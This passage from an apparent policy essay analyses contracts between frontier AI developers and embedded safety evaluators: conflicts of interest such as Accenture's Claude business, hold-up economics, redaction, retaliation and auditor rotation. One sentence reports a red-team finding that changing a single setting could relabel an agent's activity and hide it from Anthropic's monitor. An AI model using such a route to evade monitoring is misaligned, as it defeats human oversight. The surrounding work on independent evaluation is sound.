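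Outsiders can't tell how much the worry about future invitations changed the published text. The terms of the engagement let OpenAI redact any non-public information except the engagement's general scope and terms. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They also edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers would need to see the drafts to judge whether the changes in emphasis and tone made the report clearer or milder.

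The assurance also covers only the questions in scope. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models were involved, what the agents did and how they reasoned. They left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. A narrow scope was sensible for what began as a two-day visit. But an evaluator that depended on access could also give in to the developer when agreeing the scope, by leaving out an awkward question, and everything in its report could still be true.

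Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Anthropic's three tiers of access could create such pressure. SecureBio may move up a tier after its next review, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it is reviewing. METR has more access to lose, but it still wrote that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

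Evaluators have started to resist this pressure together. In September 2026 they published a letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, that lists minimum conditions, including control over their own findings and protection from retaliation. An evaluator that is alone in insisting on these terms may lose the work to a less demanding competitor, but if all qualified evaluators insist on them, a developer has nobody more compliant to hire, particularly while evaluators are scarce.

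### When the evaluator's parent company sells the model

Faculty, a part of Accenture, evaluates Anthropic's models, while another part of Accenture sells services based on them. Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, an Accenture practice dedicated to Claude, Anthropic's family of models. About 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude. The companies also planned to sell a joint product to help businesses adopt Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and to develop services for industries such as banking and healthcare.

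Accenture's sales of Claude services create a different conflict of interest from an evaluation fee. Suppose Accenture expects $100 million in profit from these sales over several years, and an adverse report from Faculty would worry enough customers to reduce that profit by 5%. Publishing the report would cost Accenture $5 million even if Anthropic did nothing to punish it. These figures are invented because neither company has published the real ones. Accenture would still lose this money if Anthropic guaranteed to keep paying Faculty regardless of its findings. The loss might be largest in regulated industries, where customers have particular reason to care about safety.

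Faculty is free to serve other developers, but doing so would only partly protect its independence. If its parent, Accenture, also earned large profits from services based on OpenAI's models, Faculty would have less reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but Accenture would still lose money from an adverse report on either. An evaluator with an exclusive contract and no other business with its client might have less reason to soften a report than a non-exclusive evaluator whose parent sells the client's products.

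Accenture also has reasons to be careful. It works for businesses and governments in many industries, and a cover-up could damage its reputation with all of them, so it has far more to lose than a small nonprofit does. Whether this protects Faculty's findings depends on who makes the decisions. If Faculty's managers are judged mainly on keeping Anthropic as a client, the possible loss to the rest of Accenture may not influence them much.

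Anthropic also depends on Accenture. It described the use of Claude Code by tens of thousands of Accenture's developers as its largest deployment ever, so it would risk losing a major customer if it retaliated against Faculty for an adverse report. That should give Faculty some freedom to criticise, but it also gives both companies a reason to settle disagreements privately.

When Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, it presented Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage because that experience teaches Accenture how businesses use AI. This is reasonable, since a consultant who has installed Claude at several banks may know about failures that a laboratory testing specialist would never see. But the same work also gives Accenture a financial interest in Claude's success.

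When NPR asked for comment, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Neither his statement nor the press releases say whether the people who sell Claude services have any influence over Faculty's budget, staff or reports. Given Griffin and Tang's results, an outsider would most want to know this, since two teams in one firm can reach different judgements if only one has to win business.

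The researchers' letter is stricter. According to The Straits Times, it says embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. A joint practice with 30,000 trained staff seems hard to reconcile with that condition. The letter appeared on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the deal.

METR can examine the same company without charging a fee or selling Claude, so its findings could help readers check Faculty's. If both studied the same question with similar access, and Faculty's conclusions were repeatedly milder, readers would have a much better reason to suspect that Accenture's other business had affected those conclusions.

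## Contract terms that protect investment and independence

Much of the harm from an exclusive contract comes from its other terms: who pays for a test that only one developer can use, how easily the developer can end the work, and who decides what gets published. The developer and evaluator can settle these terms separately from exclusivity, but a term that solves one problem often leaves another unsolved, and some terms make another problem worse.

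### Paying for the test before anyone knows the result

The most direct remedy for hold-up is for the developer to pay part of the cost while the evaluator builds the test. In the earlier example, the evaluator loses $0.5 million on a $2.0 million test because it gets only half of the test's $3.0 million value. If the developer reimburses $1.0 million of the cost, each gains $0.5 million. Any reimbursement between $0.5 million and $1.5 million would leave both better off.

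Paying a percentage of the evaluator's costs works better than paying a fixed sum. If the developer pays half of whatever the evaluator spends, the evaluator bears half the cost and later gets half the value, so it builds every test that is worth more than it costs. It also keeps improving the test until the last dollar spent adds one dollar of value, because ½*V*′(*i*) = ½ means *V*′(*i*) = 1. With a fixed payment of $1.0 million, it would stop once the last dollar spent added two dollars of value. If the evaluator expected only 40% of the value, the developer would have to pay 60% of the cost to get the same result.

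Cost sharing gives the evaluator a reason to charge one client for time spent on another. The contract can cap the charges and let an accountant check the bills. The accountant should not work for the developer, because the developer could use a dispute over time sheets to punish the evaluator for an unfavorable report.

Payment also must not depend on the findings. If the last instalment is due on "satisfactory completion", a developer that dislikes the report can call it unsatisfactory. It is safer to tie each instalment to an event an outsider could confirm, such as delivery of the tasks or completion of the agreed runs, and to have an escrow agent hold the money. Even with guaranteed payment, the evaluator may still be lenient in the hope of winning another contract.

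### What a simple contract can fix

Reimbursement requires someone to check what the evaluator spent. *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (Edlin and Reichelstein, 1996) showed that a contract can sometimes restore investment without mentioning investment at all. The two sides fix a quantity and a price in advance, then renegotiate once they know how much they need. If they can't agree on new terms, a court enforces the original ones, so the contract determines what each side gets.

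Suppose an evaluator could spend $0.5 million on software that saves it $0.1 million per test run. The developer will need either four or 12 runs, with equal probability, so the expected saving is $0.8 million. Without a contract, the evaluator would get half of that, $0.4 million, so it would not buy the software.

Now suppose the contract fixes eight runs at a set price. The evaluator keeps the whole $0.8 million saving on those eight. If the developer needs 12, the two bargain over the extra four and the evaluator gets half of the further $0.4 million saving, for a total of $1.0 million. If the developer needs only four, it pays to cancel the rest. The software has made those runs cheaper, so cancelling them saves less, and the evaluator's gain falls by $0.2 million to $0.6 million. The average is $0.8 million, the full saving, so the evaluator buys the software. In general:

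evaluator's gain = saving per run × ½(runs agreed + runs needed)

If the contract sets the agreed number at the expected number, the evaluator receives on average everything the software saves.

This works because the software lowers the evaluator's own costs. Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, studied investments that mainly benefit the other side, as a more thorough test benefits the developer. Suppose the evaluator could spend $0.3 million on improvements that make each run worth $0.1 million more to the developer. Without a contract, the evaluator would expect half of the $0.8 million gain, enough to go ahead. With eight runs at a fixed price, the developer is already entitled to the improved test on all eight:

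evaluator's gain = extra value per run × ½(runs needed − runs agreed)

The evaluator gains $0.2 million if the developer needs 12 runs and loses $0.2 million if it needs four. On average it gains nothing, so the contract that paid for the software has also removed the evaluator's incentive to improve the test.

Che and Hausch conclude that if the parties can't rule out renegotiation, and enough of the benefit from an investment goes to the other side, a contract may do no better than having none. Whether this holds depends on how the parties split the gains, and it holds for more splits as the other side's share of the benefit grows. A contract could help if both sides could commit not to renegotiate it, but few developers and evaluators could, because models and release dates change so often.

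Both papers assume that a court cannot observe the investment itself. With an AI test, a court can observe some of the investment, such as staff hours and computing bills, so cost sharing still helps. But a court cannot observe ingenuity, so a contract can get a test built, while the test's quality depends more on whether the evaluator earns a reputation by publishing its methods.

### Access dates and the length of the contract

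An evaluator that reserves staff for a test loses money if the developer provides access late. If four people cost $10,000 a week each, a two-week delay costs the evaluator $80,000. A late fee of that size would compensate the evaluator but would be small for a developer that loses $1 million for each week a release is delayed. A right to one extra day of testing for each day lost gives the developer a stronger reason to provide access on time, because the extra testing can delay the release.

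The evaluator could abuse that right by claiming that access was incomplete. The contract should therefore define access, for example as a named version of the model, a copy without safeguards, a token budget and an engineer who answers questions. Charnock and colleagues want the parties to agree on access rights before a review starts and to set up a procedure for later requests, since nobody can foresee every need. The developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing a later request.

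Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI may withhold information because providing it is technically infeasible, or to protect security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Outsiders will often struggle to tell whether information was withheld because it is unfavourable or because it is valuable, so the agreement also lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. A developer may find it easier to grant a reasonable request than to have Apollo report the refusal, and this pressure works faster than a court could.

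Charnock and colleagues compare three options for the length of an assessment: a fixed period, a flexible one that ends when the evaluator has answered the agreed questions, and a continuous presence. A fixed period is easy to budget for but may end just as the evaluator finds something interesting. A flexible one needs a maximum length, or the two sides may disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. Continuous assessment spreads the work of learning the systems over many tests and lets the evaluator check whether fixes last. But it also keeps the same people close to the developer for years, so Charnock and colleagues suggest having evaluator staff who are not embedded review their findings periodically.

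A minimum term protects the evaluator only if the developer can't easily end it early. The contract could allow termination only for a short list of causes, such as a serious security breach. Alternatively, it could let the developer leave at any time for a fee, so that the developer doesn't have to keep people it no longer trusts in its offices. Suppose the client is worth $5 million to the evaluator and an adverse report carries a 40% chance of dismissal. A termination payment of $4 million would reduce the evaluator's expected loss from such a report from $2 million to $0.4 million. A long term also locks the developer in, so the contract needs to adjust the price when the work changes, which the contract between General Motors and Fisher Body did not do.

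### Narrowing the exclusivity clause

An exclusivity clause that binds the whole evaluation organisation for years usually restricts more than the developer needs. The developer can protect its secrets by reserving one of the evaluator's teams and requiring its members to wait before they work with a rival. If it also wants a head start, it can buy exclusive use of a test for a few months.

The best economic case for a wider ban was that it protects the developer's investment in training it provides and rivals could exploit. In the earlier example, the training costs the developer $1.0 million and returns $0.7 million without a ban or $1.2 million with one, so the developer provides it only with the ban.

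An exit payment of $0.5 million has the same effect. If the evaluator must pay that sum to leave for a rival after the training, the developer's gain from providing the training rises from $0.7 million to $1.2 million. The evaluator keeps most of its bargaining position. With the figures used earlier, it would get $6.2 million, compared with $4.2 million under the ban (before any payment for signing). The exit payment should be no larger than the developer's documented training costs, since a large one could keep rivals from hiring the evaluator. It should also shrink as the training goes out of date, and it should not apply if the developer ends the contract.

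### Publication deadlines and a neutral referee

A developer with no deadline for redactions can use delay as a veto. If it spends five months reviewing a report, it may have replaced the model by the time anyone reads it. A deadline solves this if the developer's silence counts as consent. The contract might give the developer 20 working days to mark passages that fall into agreed categories, after which the evaluator may publish everything else.

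The two sides will still disagree about particular passages, and a dispute procedure protects the evaluator's findings best if someone other than the developer makes the final decision. They could appoint a referee in advance who has the necessary clearance and no other business with either side. The referee would rule within ten days on whether a passage falls within the agreed categories. The referee would not need the power to order publication, and developers might share less if an outsider could release their information. A public statement that a redaction went beyond the contract would embarrass the developer without revealing the secret. OpenAI lists dispute resolution and publication periods among the protocols for its November assessments.

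Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause, under which the developer can block the findings but must let the evaluator disclose the purpose and dates of the work. This might persuade a nervous developer to take part. But developers with bad results would have the most reason to use the clause, and readers who knew this would treat a disclosure without findings as a warning. A developer that expected this suspicion would gain less from the clause, but that protection is weak when most readers don't follow the details.

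Evidence too sensitive to publish can still go to people with authority inside the company. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a named senior employee be accountable for the developer's response, and that evaluators take serious unresolved problems to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt. Directors, however, also have an interest in the company's success.

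### Protection from retaliation

A developer can punish an evaluator by suing it, suspending its accounts or leaving it out of the next round of testing. Charnock and colleagues suggest a contractual safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Software companies make similar promises to researchers who report security flaws. The promise would lapse if the evaluator went outside the scope, so the evaluator would also have a reason to stay within it.

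Lost access is harder to deal with because the developer can always give another explanation. A contract could reverse the burden of proof. If the developer cut access within six months of an adverse report, it would have to show the referee an unrelated reason. This would deter only quick retaliation, since the developer could wait until the six months had passed.

A developer's employees who help an evaluator may need protection too. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. He does not claim to know if the dismissals were justified, but thinks they may discourage others from talking to evaluators. An agreement that protects only the evaluator's staff would not help these employees. The agreement could also list the subjects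 they may discuss freely and preserve their legal rights as whistleblowers.

### Pooled funding and assignment by a third party

The terms described so far restrain a developer that still chooses and pays its evaluator. The Gujarat experiment removed both powers and produced better results. Kalkar and colleagues treat separating the payer from the evaluator as a design problem with several parts: collecting the money, allocating it, selecting qualified organisations and paying them.

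A pool greatly weakens the link between an evaluator's income and one developer's approval. But the developer still controls access, so it could bargain over scope. A pool can also distort which tests get built. A developer that pays the same levy whatever it requests has a reason to ask for a $2 million test that is worth only $1 million to it. If it paid half the cost of each bespoke test and the pool paid the rest, it would ask only for tests worth at least half their cost to it. That would be about right if the public gained as much from the test as the developer did. The pool's managers could themselves commission tests that the developer would rather not have.

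Assignment by a third party deals with leniency more directly, because a developer can't reward an evaluator it doesn't choose. But frequent reassignment discourages specialised work. Suppose a test costs $2.0 million to build and is worth $0.75 million on each of four releases, and a lottery among four evaluators determines who tests each release. The evaluator that wins the first release can expect to test 1.75 releases in total, so the test would be worth only about $1.3 million to it, too little to justify building it. Assigning one evaluator to all four releases would avoid this problem, as would letting the pool of evaluators own the test and pass it on to whoever is assigned next.

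The body that assigns evaluators also has to know who is competent, and it may itself come under industry influence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's status. It also recommends standard terms of engagement, which need no new funding system, so that a developer can't shop around for an evaluator willing to accept worse terms.

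| Term | Investment | Hold-up | Access | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for building, whatever the findings | Gets the test built; does less for quality | Protects the evaluator; the developer risks paying for poor work | Little effect | Removes one way to punish a bad report |
| Guaranteed access dates | Reduces the risk of idle staff | Limits delay by the developer; the evaluator may exploit extensions | Secures what the list names | Makes cut-short tests less likely |
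| Minimum term, limited termination | Encourages it until the end approaches | Protects the evaluator; locks the developer in | Gives time to learn the systems | Strong protection until renewal |
| Narrow, short exclusivity | Can protect training by the developer | Leaves the evaluator most of its alternatives | May open sensitive systems | Other clients reduce dependence |
| Publication deadline and referee | Rewards thorough work with reputation | Stops the developer bargaining over publication | May make the developer more guarded | Strong, except for redacted evidence |
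| Protection from retaliation | Makes future work more secure | Weakens threats to withdraw access | Helps preserve it | Strong where retaliation is provable |
| Common pool | Suits general tests; may neglect bespoke ones | Ends bargaining over fees only | Developer still controls it | Strong |
| Third-party assignment | Weak if assignments are short | Neither side can choose a more pliable partner | Developer may distrust a stranger | Strong, if the assigner is independent |

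### What the texts of 2025 and 2026 ask for

Evaluators and developers have written down their preferred terms several times since 2025. They agree most on pay. The September letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), rules out any payment or reward that depends on the findings. GovAI, the research organisation behind Charnock and colleagues' paper, takes the same position. So does SecureBio, which helped to write the Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, and has published an account of how it applies the standard.

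Evaluators can be paid without their pay depending on results. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money for other engagements, and discloses which arrangement applies. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic was discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding. The Forum's letter goes further than the others on what happens after a bad report, calling for arrangements that leave evaluators confident their funding will continue.

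| Text | Payment | Other business | Several evaluators | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | May cover costs; never depends on results | Disclose conflicts; no control by developers | No stated requirement | Protected intellectual property and hazardous details; say if it affects the conclusions |
| AI Evaluator Forum, minimum conditions | Never depends on findings; must survive bad ones | No other significant business; no ownership | Required, across the main risks | Time-limited, for a short list of critical interests |
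| OpenAI's September principles, as reported | Not mentioned | Disclose conflicts | Not mentioned | Developers may protect sensitive information |
| METR's October proposal, as reported | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Be open about redactions and limits on access |
| Apollo Research, norms and pilot terms | No work that would misrepresent its results | Staff with a financial interest stand aside | Not mentioned | Confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavourable |
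| Charnock and colleagues (GovAI) | Never depends on the outcome | No significant commercial ties | Where one lacks the expertise | Narrow and time-limited; say if it affects the conclusions |

The texts differ more on an evaluator's other dealings with the developer. The Forum and GovAI want evaluators to have no significant commercial ties to the developer beyond the evaluation. Under OpenAI's principles, as The Indian Express summarised them, the parties should disclose conflicts of interest, and SecureBio promises to do so. Apollo Research's norms exclude staff who have a financial interest in the company under evaluation. That rule would exclude an engineer who owns shares in the developer, but it would not cover an evaluator whose parent company sells the developer's products.

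Disclosure alone helps readers only if they know how much to discount a report. A ban is clearer, but it shrinks an already small field of evaluators, and the parties would have to agree on what "significant" means. A few thousand dollars of consultancy surely isn't significant and Accenture's joint practice with Anthropic surely is, but many possible arrangements fall between the two.

The Forum is also the firmest about using more than one organisation. It wants developers to embed several and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other and with company staff. GovAI recommends using several organisations when one alone lacks the range of skills. OpenAI's September principles, as reported, don't cover this, but ITPro reported that OpenAI promised in November to keep working with several third parties for the sake of "diverse expertise and approaches".

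A developer that promised to use only one evaluator would break the Forum's second condition, but an evaluator that promised not to serve rivals would not directly break any of the five. The ban on other business covers only the evaluator's dealings with the developer it examines. The letter therefore does not rule out the form of exclusivity that makes an evaluator most dependent, although an evaluator with a single client would find it difficult to meet the letter's requirement for secure funding.

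SecureBio and GovAI both rule out redacting a finding because it is unfavourable, as does Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. The permitted grounds for redaction vary. The Forum would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. GovAI says its limits resemble those proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which allow developers to redact anything commercially sensitive. That could cover much of what an evaluator learns about training. Anthropic's redactions of the reasons for its faster progress would probably be allowed under either list, so the wording matters less than who decides whether a passage qualifies.

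According to Reuters, METR's proposal of 14 October asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access and redactions. The proposal is known only from a single sentence in that report, which Channel NewsAsia carried. The Forum's letter also calls for candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

OpenAI's November agreements fall short of this. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist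 yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

An employee with a serious concern might well want to keep the conversation secret from the company. Apollo can report that the restriction existed, but not what it missed as a result.

### An exclusive contract, redrafted

Suppose a contract bars the evaluator from serving any rival developer, requires the developer's approval to publish, and lets the developer end it at a month's notice. The evaluator also pays for the $2.0 million test itself. On the earlier figures, it would lose $0.5 million on the test, so it has no reason to build it. If it did build the test and found a serious weakness, reporting the weakness would cost it an expected $2 million and staying quiet would cost $1 million, so it would have good reason to stay quiet.

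| Original term | Redraft |
|---|---|
| Evaluator pays for the test | Developer reimburses half the cost as the evaluator spends it |
| Developer may leave at a month's notice | Three-year term, ending early only for listed causes that a referee confirms |
| Evaluator may not serve rivals | Six reserved staff, who wait three months before working inside a rival; everyone else is free |
| Developer has sole use of the test | Sole use for six months, after which the evaluator may reuse it |
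| Developer approves publication | 20 working days to mark redactions in agreed categories, then publication |

The first two changes reverse both results even if the ban on serving rivals stays. Reimbursing $1.0 million turns the evaluator's loss into a $0.5 million gain and leaves the developer with $0.5 million. If the guaranteed term cuts the chance of losing the client from 40% to 5%, the expected cost of candour falls from $2 million to $0.25 million, below the $1 million cost of silence. The 5% allows for the developer finding a pretext to end the contract. With these figures, candour costs the evaluator less than silence as long as the chance of losing the client stays below 20%.

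Narrowing the ban also helps because a second client of the same size would double the expected cost of silence to $2 million. The evaluator needs the new publication rule to be candid, because the developer could have stopped the report under the original terms.

The guarantee weakens as the three years run out. In the first year, most of the income the evaluator is counting on is guaranteed, but in the last few months nearly all of it depends on renewal, which the developer can refuse without giving a reason. If the next contract is also worth $5 million and an adverse report again carries a 40% chance of losing it, the expected cost is again $2 million for reporting candidly and $1 million for staying silent. Even a finding from the first year may count against the evaluator if the developer remembers it at renewal, so 5% may be optimistic from the start.

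Investment also falls as the contract nears its end. If a new test needs four releases to pay for itself and only one remains, the evaluator would lose money by building it. In the final year, the evaluator will reuse old tests unless the developer agrees to pay whatever cost of a new test is still unrecovered when the contract ends.

The parties could decide on renewal a year early, before the final reports. This would protect later findings from the pressure to win renewal, but shift that pressure to the reports issued just before the decision. They could instead let a third party decide, but they would again face the problem of finding an independent one. They could also rule out renewal.

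An evaluator whose contract cannot be renewed has nothing to gain by pleasing the developer. But if it has no other clients, being caught in a cover-up would do it little harm. A non-renewable contract therefore works best when the evaluator is free to find its next client before the contract ends.

### Fee caps and rotation from financial auditing

Financial regulators have dealt with the same two pressures, dependence on a large client and the hope of being kept on. Under the international ethics code for accountants, an audit firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for two years in a row must add safeguards to protect its independence. If this continues for five years, the firm must normally resign.

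If an AI evaluator were funded only by developers' fees, capping each developer's share of its income at 15% would require at least seven clients, more than the number of developers that buy much embedded testing. Under this cap, the evaluator could agree not to serve a developer's rivals only if most of its income came from other sources. With $20 million a year in grants, for example, it could accept about $3.5 million a year from one developer.

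The cap would also have to apply to the right organisation, because Anthropic's payments may be a small part of Accenture's income but a large part of Faculty's. A cap on fees would not cover much of Accenture's financial interest in Claude, because Accenture's own customers pay for its Claude work. It also would not cover an evaluator that charges nothing but depends on free access.

A rotation term limits how long an evaluator can keep renewing its contract. In financial auditing, American law requires the partner who leads a company's audit to hand over the role after five years, and the European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten, with extensions in some cases. A new auditor has no friendships to protect and may notice what the last one had stopped questioning. It also knows that a successor will review its work.

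But rotation loses relationship-specific investment. In March 2026, a METR employee attacking Anthropic's monitoring system found that changing a single setting could relabel an AI agent's activity and hide it from the monitor. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR said that some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. When the evaluator leaves, much of that knowledge is lost, and the developer's engineers have to explain the systems again to its replacement.

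If a new team needs two months to learn a developer's systems, it spends a sixth of its time learning under yearly rotation, but only a thirtieth if teams rotate every five years. Five years is a sensible period for auditing company accounts, whose rules change little from year to year. In AI, it would cover many generations of models and give an evaluator time to become part of the developer's routine. Shorter periods lose more time to learning, and there may be no qualified replacement.

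Rotating staff within one organisation loses less knowledge than changing organisations. If an evaluator replaced two of its six embedded staff each year, each person would stay for three years, and four people who knew the systems would always be there to teach the newcomers. This reduces the influence of personal loyalty but not the organisation's wish to keep the client, so the evaluator would still need other income or a renewal decision that the developer doesn't control.
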